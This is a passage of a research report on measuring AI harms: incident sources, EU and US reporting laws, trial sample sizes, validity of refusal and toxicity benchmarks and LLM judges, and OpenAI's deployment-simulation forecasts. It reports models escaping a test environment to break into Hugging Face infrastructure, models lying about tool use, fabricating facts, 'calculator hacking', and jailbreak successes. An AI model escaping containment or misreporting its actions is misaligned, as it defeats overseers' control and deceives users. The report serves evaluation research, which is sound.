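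**Lawsuits.** A lawsuit can record both a conversation and an injury, which few other sources do. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, and many injured people never sue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the number of filings reflects the legal market's response to AI as well as the underlying harm. One large settlement could prompt many suits over older events.

**Crime and health statistics.** Official and industry records can cover far more victims than news stories do, but they seldom show whether AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count data breaches at large financial firms that resulted from AI-enabled attacks, but concluded they could not classify the trend. In annual reports by the telecom company Verizon, breaches at financial and insurance firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector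 rose from 927 to 1,300. They thought the fall was probably due to noise and a change in which organizations supplied data. Similarly, hospital records and death certificates do not routinely include whether the patient had been talking to a chatbot.

**Surveys** can reach people who have told nobody else about a harm. However, the surveys that Mengesha and colleagues found mostly measure use. In a spring 2025 survey, 52% of US teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support. Such figures help estimate the number of users, which is the denominator of a harm rate, but they do not count injuries.

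A regular survey of likely targets is probably the best way to measure harassment. Counts of complaints to online platforms may include the same incident several times, and harm rates for deepfakes also lack a reliable denominator. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub. But surveys have limits too, since targets often can't tell whether a model wrote the message they received, and a survey about self-harm can't include people who have died.

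### What companies must report

Mandatory reports could reduce this dependence on the press. The broadest relevant duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes an AI malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious harm to property (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A suicide after a chatbot encouraged it might well qualify.

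The Act's code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what companies report under the code, including the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model's part in it. Companies have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on severity. Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has to combine or publish these reports.

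A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as some hiring and medical systems. It was due to begin on August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). But in July The National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this source is likely to produce few reports before those dates.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to a handful of frontier developers, and Mengesha and colleagues describe it as covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. A California State Assembly analysis puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so one person's suicide or an ordinary fraud would fall far below it. Developers normally have 15 days to report. A report must give the nature and date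 of the incident and whether a frontier model was involved, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), although the state will start publishing a summary in 2027.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes an incident in July 2026 that showed how far the two regimes differ. During an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold.

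New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override the reporting duties in all three states. The White House told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately. Officials are still designing a federal reporting process, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

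None of the reports described here could be used to calculate a rate, because they don't have to include how many people used the model or how many conversations they had. A rate can fall even as the number of incidents rises, as it did with automated vehicles. The US road safety regulator recorded 537 incidents with injury or property damage involving these vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so incidents fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their annual mileage as well as their crashes. A similar rule for chatbots would be feasible, because AI companies already know how many users and conversations they have.

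### How many people a test needs

Suppose a developer solves the data problem and can learn which users come to harm. It gives the old model to one group and the new model to another, then compares the rates. By the usual formula, the number of users it needs in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the share of users harmed with the old model and p₂ the share harmed with the new one. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction when there is none.

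| Users harmed with the old model | To detect a 50% fall | To detect a 20% fall | To detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 350,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 3.5 million | 15 million |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 350 million | 1.5 billion |

Detecting a 20% fall in injuries requires about 640 injured people across the two groups, however rare the harm is. A study of a rarer harm needs more users to reach that number. If investigators find only half of the injuries, they need twice as many users.

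At 1 in 10,000, the test would need 7 million users, which is less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in December 2025. Finding the 640 who were injured would be the hard part. At 1 in a million, the test would need about 700 million, or most of ChatGPT's users.

These figures are also based on the new model lowering the total injury rate by a fifth, which is optimistic if most injuries have other causes. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users is injured during the study and the old model contributed to 1% of those injuries. Even if the new model prevented all the injuries the old one contributed to, the total would fall by only 1%, and detecting that change would take about 1.6 billion users per group. National health statistics could therefore easily miss a real improvement.

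The formula does not work for the amount of money lost, because a few enormous losses can outweigh thousands of small ones. A study of how much people lose to fraud might need far more participants than a study of how many people lose anything.

One remedy is to study people at higher risk, as the arrhythmia trial did by enrolling heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats. If 1 in 100 users with explicit signs of suicidal planning were later injured, detecting a 20% drop in injuries would take about 35,000 such users per group. If 0.15% of weekly users show these signs, as at OpenAI, a company would need about 47 million weekly users to fill both groups. The company would have to select participants before assigning them to models, since a new model could change who reveals suicidal thoughts. The result would not cover people who never mention such thoughts.

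### Composite and intermediate outcomes

Medical researchers often deal with rare outcomes by combining several into a composite, such as death, heart attack or stroke. An AI developer could similarly count users who do any of the following: die by suicide, receive hospital treatment for self-harm or call an ambulance. If two outcomes each affect 1 in 10,000 users, with no overlap, and the new model cuts both by 20%, combining them reduces the number of users needed per group from 3.5 million to 1.8 million.

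The gain disappears if the model affects only one of the outcomes. The composite then falls by 10%, and the test needs about 7.5 million users per group, more than twice as many as for the affected outcome alone. Adding outcomes that a safeguard is unlikely to change therefore makes a real benefit harder to detect.

A composite outcome can also hide an increase in its most serious component. If hospital visits fell from 100 to 70 while deaths rose from 2 to 6, the total would fall by about a quarter, but most people would not call that an improvement. Developers should choose the components before they see any results and report each one separately, even when there are too few deaths to draw conclusions about them.

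The alternative is to measure an intermediate outcome, such as bad replies to users at risk. If 10% of these users got a bad reply from the old model, detecting a 20% fall would take only about 3,200 of them per group, and the company could have an answer in days. But bad replies are another surrogate, so someone still has to show that preventing them prevents injuries.

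## Checking what refusal and toxicity scores measure

Refusal rates and toxicity scores, like counts of bad replies, are only as good as the labels they are based on. Testers need to establish what a score measures before asking whether it predicts injuries. Psychologists have long had this problem with traits they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. They call the trait a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct and not something else.

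Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, take the strict view that a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. For a refusal benchmark, the construct would be a general tendency to decline harmful requests. This tendency could well exist, because developers train models to refuse. But a model can also pass a refusal test because it lacks the knowledge to answer, or because the judge model mislabels its response.

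Benchmark makers rarely check what their scores measure. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, summarize a review of 445 benchmark articles, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which found that disputed definitions, reused data and minimal statistical testing were the norm. A tester can check whether the prompts measure one thing, whether the judge's ratings match people's ratings, whether the score still separates models and whether it tracks something else, such as general ability.

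### The audit of HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, averages five benchmarks into one safety score. Four of the five appear to measure refusal of harmful requests, and Stewart and colleagues tested whether they do, using data accessed in June 2026. On three of the four (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every prompt, so the results varied too little to analyze. Only the HarmBench results, with an average pass rate of 0.67, varied enough to analyze.

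The team used pass/fail results for each of 81 models on each of 398 HarmBench prompts. Two judge models had rated every response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it the top rating. The prompts included 199 direct requests, 99 "contextual" requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

To analyze the table, the team used item response theory, a method from educational testing. A raw exam mark treats every question alike. Item response theory instead estimates each student's ability together with each question's difficulty, and also how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the models are the students and the prompts are the questions. In the basic version, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

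P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates models. If θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If θ is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for a prompt with a = 1 and 95% for a prompt with a = 3.

If one tendency drives all the responses, a single θ for each model should predict them well, but if models refuse different kinds of request for different reasons, each model needs several θs. The team fitted both kinds of statistical model to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, doing this five times with a new random split each time. They measured the errors with log-loss, which is lower when the predictions give more probability to what happened. Predicting the average pass rate every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

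| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One tendency, basic version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One tendency, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three tendencies (direct, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven tendencies (by type of harm) | 0.255 | 77% |

The best one-tendency version also gives each prompt a minimum pass rate that applies even to the most compliant model. The three-tendency version still predicted better in all five splits, so the HarmBench score does not measure a single tendency to refuse. The audit doesn't show how many tendencies there are, because versions with three and seven predict about equally well.

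Much of the problem seems to come from the copyright prompts. Whether a model reproduces a protected text probably depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to help a criminal. The tendencies to refuse direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright tendency correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. When the team removed the copyright prompts, a two-tendency model did better than the basic one-tendency model in every split, but only slightly (0.278 versus 0.293, where lower is better). A score based on the remaining 298 prompts would therefore come much closer to measuring one tendency.

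Combining the prompt types in one score can hide a large difference between models. Suppose model A passes 80% of the direct and contextual prompts and 40% of the copyright ones, while model B passes 70% of each. Both score 70% overall, but B fails 30% of the direct and contextual prompts and A fails only 20%.

The audit also compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11, after matching them by estimated tendency to refuse. If HarmBench measured one tendency, matched models would pass each prompt equally often, but the companies' pass rates differed on 13 prompts. When the team scored the three kinds of prompt separately, only one prompt showed a difference. A likely explanation is that the companies' models have different strengths, which the single score mixes together. But the team calculated the separate scores from the same prompts it was checking, so scoring them separately could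 also have hidden real differences.

The result applies only to one release of one leaderboard, as scored by HELM's judges. But anyone who uses HELM Safety to compare how well current models refuse relies almost entirely on HarmBench, and should ask for separate results on its three kinds of prompt.

### Judge models and human labels

Judge models often agree well with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the judge and a human annotator labeled 185 responses for harmful help and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with people on 80 samples at least as well as people agreed with each other.

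Many of a judge's flags can be false alarms even if its overall agreement with people is high, as can also happen with classifiers that detect suicidal thoughts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, and a person checked the judge's labels on 855 pairs of responses.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judge and person | 95% | 87% |
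| Responses the judge called unsafe | 114 | 287 |
| Responses the person called unsafe | 83 | 177 |
| Responses that only the judge called unsafe | 35 | 112 |

Memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points when the judge labeled them, but by only 11 when the person did. The judge made more false alarms with memory than without it, which nearly doubled the apparent effect. A developer who compares two models faces the same risk if one model's style makes its responses harder for the judge to classify.

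False alarms can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge catches 95% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 4.5% of safe ones, as in the test without memory. If a new model cuts unsafe responses from 10% to 1%, the share that the judge flags falls only from 13.6% to 5.4%.

Judges do worst on ambiguous responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels from adversarial tests and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. People labeled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the clear refusals that judges usually score correctly. On some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so using a panel of judges would not reliably fix the errors.

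The accuracy of LLM judges also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they are better at spotting explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Style affects their judgments too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment in which opening a response with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, so a model could improve its score by sounding more apologetic.

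Giving the judge a written safety policy may not make it apply that policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges policies that departed from the usual idea of safety, for example by declaring sexual content acceptable. The judges mostly kept applying their own standards. Explanations of unfamiliar slang and events did help, raising the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06. A developer with unusual rules should therefore check the judge against a sample that people have labeled under those rules.

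Testers should also report missed harms separately from false alarms, as *Know Thy Judge* (2025) does. Overall agreement doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes, and missed harms are usually the more dangerous kind. Gautam and colleagues found that their smallest judge passed, or rated as minor, 44% of the failures that a frontier model had rated as severe, compared with about 10% for their two larger local judges.

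### Refusing a request and withholding help

A refusal score would not measure danger even if every refusal were identified correctly, because a model can agree to a dangerous request and then give vague, wrong or invented instructions. In 2024 Souly and colleagues built a test called StrongREJECT to separate these "empty jailbreaks" from responses that would help a wrongdoer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites later work that found a large fraction of supposed jailbreak successes were useless in practice.

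A low refusal rate can therefore exaggerate the danger of a weak model, and a rising refusal rate can hide growing danger as models become more capable. Suppose an old model refuses 60% of harmful requests and a quarter of its other responses are useful, so 10% of harmful requests get useful help. A new, more capable model refuses 85%, but four-fifths of its other responses are useful. The refusal rate has risen by 25 points, but the share of harmful requests that get useful help has also risen, from 10% to 12%.

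*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* deals with this by asking its judge, for each response, whether the model declined and whether it gave harmful content that someone could use. The second question is closer to harm but much harder to answer, because a judge without expert knowledge may mistake confident nonsense for real help.

Human labels do not always measure the damage a model could do. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would have failed. Such labels are a reasonable measure of the model's willingness to comply.

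### What toxicity classifiers reward

Toxicity classifiers are also judges, and researchers have studied one of them, Perspective API, for years. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free classifier in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the raters who labeled the training data could call a comment toxic if it met either condition alone. Toxic comments also don't always drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

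The classifier also scores a text without information about who wrote it or for whom. An early version rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Researchers later found that the classifier scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts around the Perspective classifier, and it became a standard test of language models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes the test. The dataset has 100,000 sentences from the web, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Each sentence is split in two, a model continues the first half 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. One of the main results is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

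In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed toxic documents from a model's training data, steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote and filtered its output. Together, these methods reduced the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 8%.

They then asked people to rate samples of the output. On average, the human ratings and the automatic scores both fell, so the methods made the text less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, people disagreed with most of the classifier's scores above 0.75. In one heavily filtered model, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore have removed harmless mentions of gay people instead of abuse.

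The filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. The strictest filter removed 78% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size. Predictions worsened more for text about women than for text about men, more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

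In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern with four detoxification methods applied to GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 100 tweets. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the detoxified models wrote worse continuations of tweets in African-American English and tended to change the subject.

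Xu and colleagues trace these failures to the training labels. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it targets. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity, and a model trained to avoid high scores learns to avoid both.

Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so they don't show how severe this problem is in today's models. But they show that a toxicity score can improve both because the model produces less abuse and because it works less well for some of the people most exposed to abuse.

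### When the classifier changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman's team had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen by about half, from roughly 22,000 to 11,000.

The same thing happened to results for language models. HELM, the broader leaderboard from the makers of HELM Safety, had toxicity scores for 37 models. When the team rescored the old outputs, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. A detoxification method published only months earlier also looked better after rescoring, as its average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A developer who compares a new model's score with an old published one may therefore report progress that came entirely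 from a change in the classifier. Rescoring both models' outputs on the same day avoids this problem.

That remedy will soon be unavailable for Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will remain useful for historical comparisons, but after that date nobody outside the company will be able to score a new model's outputs on the old scale.

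The replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard, whose weights anyone can download, lets testers write their own definition of harmful text. That makes the definition explicit, but two teams can compare results only if they use the same definition and model version.

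### Scores that no longer separate models

A pass rate near 100% may mean that models refuse reliably, that the prompts are too easy or that the models recognize the test. In any of these cases, the test is little help in choosing between models. If two models pass 93 and 96 of 100 prompts, the three-point gap is about one standard error, so two equally safe models would often differ by as much. The test can still show that a new model is much worse than earlier ones, so it is worth continuing to run.

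Harder prompts restore the differences between models but also change what the score means. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), 11 of 22 models refused every request in one jailbreak test, but none had a perfect score when results were averaged over three versions of the test. One model's result on the harder test can't be compared with another's on the easier one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on such mismatched comparisons.

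### Safety scores and general ability

Ren and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that apparent progress in safety can be hard to separate from progress in general ability. If a score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can report a safety gain without having done any safety work. Still, a correlation with ability does not make a score invalid, since recognizing a dangerous request requires understanding it.

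Wang and colleagues tested the relationship in July 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured ability with GPQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

The correlation between safety scores and MMLU scores depended on the benchmark and on which of its statistics was used. R-Judge, for example, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16.

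R-Judge's official score, F1, has a more basic flaw. It combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

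AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks, and its score depends on how much of each task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest on AgentHarm. It is a small model that recognized only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge, so its AgentHarm score may partly reflect an inability to do the tasks.

The evidence is better for jailbreak refusal scores, which had a correlation with general ability of 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across a larger group of 41. After adjusting for ability, the team found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and jailbreak refusals in 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Psychologists call this kind of agreement between different tests of the same behavior convergent validity. Refusal scores therefore seem to measure something beyond general ability, although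 the interval is wide and neither test measures harm to people.

Correlations between these scores can be misleading when few models are tested. AgentHarm safety and accuracy on R-Judge's safe records appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Warning signs, and the case for imperfect scores

Readers can look for several signs that a score has failed at this step, and each has a practical remedy.

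| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A model that refuses everything gets a top score | Test harmless requests as well |
| Almost every model passes | Add harder prompts and rerun all the models |
| One kind of prompt accounts for the whole gain | Report each kind separately |
| People reject most of the remaining flags | Have people label new samples from each model |
| The same text gets a different score at a later date | Rescore every model with one version of the classifier |
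| The score follows a knowledge test more closely than another safety test | Compare models of similar ability |

A judge that is too strict with every model can still rank them correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows which of two people is heavier. Welbl and colleagues' results support this up to a point, since the average human and automatic ratings fell together even when the classifier was wrong about most of the worst-scoring texts.

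Gautam and colleagues tested the idea more directly, with eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. One AI model played the user, the tested model replied, and a third model judged the conversation. The researchers compared ordinary models with versions altered to remove their refusal behavior. With the larger user and judge models, a randomly chosen score from an ordinary model was better than one from its altered version at least 89% of the time. The choice of tested model also explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of user or judge model. But single runs were noisy, and an ordinary model's score from one run was typically 8.3 points from its ten-run average on a 100-point scale.

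But removing a model's refusals creates a much larger difference than most new releases do. A judge's errors also leave a ranking unchanged only if they affect both models equally, and they did not for the agents with and without memory. Changing the questioner also altered the size of the gaps between models. Even a valid measure may not give a single ranking. When Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis and Gemma 3 for use in Norway's public sector, which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and on how they measured risk.

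## Checking whether the scores predict behavior after release

A refusal score can be accurate for the test prompts and still be a poor guide to how often the behavior occurs in real use. A developer can check this by recording its tests' predictions before release and comparing them with live conversations afterwards. OpenAI has done this for several models, using a method it calls deployment simulation.

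### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations with newer models. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
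3. Search these replies for kinds of bad behavior that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
4. Fix the judge model's instructions, have it label every reply, and calculate how common each kind of bad behavior is. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, have the same judge label real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

The team tracked 20 kinds of bad behavior in about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly ways of misleading or frustrating the user, such as inventing the results of a web search.

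Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered them publicly before the release and revised them afterwards, having improved the simulation but not yet looked at the results. For the earlier models, they reconstructed what the method would have predicted.

The researchers compared the method with Challenging Prompts, a benchmark of difficult conversations that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The benchmark covers nine of the 20 behaviors.

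### How well the forecasts did

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

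The table shows five of the 27 cases. Each cell gives the old model's rate, then the new model's.

| Release and behavior | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Simulation, per 100,000 replies | Real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to 5.1, violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2, sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |
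| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, nonviolent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |

For sexual content, GPT-5.2 had a better test score than GPT-5.1, but its failure rate after release was two-thirds higher. Simulation also wrongly predicted an improvement. For nonviolent wrongdoing, failures on the test fell to zero, while the failure rate after release fell by only 14%.

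Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. No model failed any extremism prompt, so the test could not detect a change, even though the real rate changed by a factor of at least 2.5 in all three cases. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, so much of the difference between the methods comes from the extremism test.

Thirteen cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the cases are independent, the exact 95% interval for the accuracy of Challenging Prompts runs from 25% to 81%, so the benchmark could be useless for predicting direction or fairly good at it.

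Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of a behavior and a release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But because some of these behaviors are nearly a hundred times as common as others, predicting that each rate would stay the same would also give a strong correlation.

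Williams and colleagues compared that simple prediction with their own simulation-based prediction for GPT-5.4, scoring each by how probable it made the observed counts. They had predicted that simulation would score better. It did for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but it was not significantly better overall (p = 0.66).

| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
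|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

Simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the old model's rate. But it was badly wrong about fabricated facts. It also underestimated calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. That estimate was too low by a factor of 21, and most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated setup and the real product. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the product, the simulation's largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

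Simulation was most useful when behavior changed a lot. It beat the no-change prediction for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. But a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviors will change a lot, so it can't use simulation only where it works best.

Simulation gave better estimates than Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 behaviors. The p-value was 0.006 in the blind analysis but rose to 0.047 after the researchers fixed an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse. Because they made the fix after seeing the results, they do not treat simulation's advantage as confirmed.

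### What the forecasts leave out

The study compares the same judge's labels before and after release. If the judge makes the same mistakes both times, a forecast can be accurate even though the labels are wrong. This matters most for rare behaviors. The judge flagged GPT-5.4 for self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, so two false alarms per 100,000 would account for more than half of the flags.

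The study tests whether the scores predict the model's behavior after release, but not whether that behavior leads to harm. Even perfect labels would describe only what the model wrote. The researchers did not follow up with users, so they don't know whether anyone acted on a reply or was harmed.

The sample also leaves out much of the traffic that matters for deliberate misuse. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and use through the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to the model. It also excludes people who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and someone planning a crime has a reason to opt out.

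Each simulation covers only one reply in a conversation that the user had with the old model, so it can't show how an attacker would respond to the new model's refusals. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts covered ordinary traffic rather than persistent attackers.

The method also doesn't work for rare disasters. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses.

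A change in the real rate after release may also have causes other than the new model. For the typical behavior, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Users' habits change, and OpenAI adjusts its instructions to the model. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model over the same period would separate these effects from the model's own.

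The method has had little validation since. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them, and a forecast can be checked only if the developer keeps the same measurement until the results arrive.

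Agents are also difficult to test because their behavior depends on files, websites and other tools that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent.

A third model then tried to tell the real ending of each task from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original task, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So simulated tasks can look realistic, but accurate forecasts of what agents do after release would be stronger evidence.

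### A version for outside evaluators

OpenAI ran this study on its own models with data that nobody else can see. Outsiders are starting to get some access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project in which its staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviors such as deception and manipulation. But most evaluators need a method that works without the company's cooperation.

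One option is to replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with live traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

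Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge recognize deception. Without that reasoning, the average error for misleading behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

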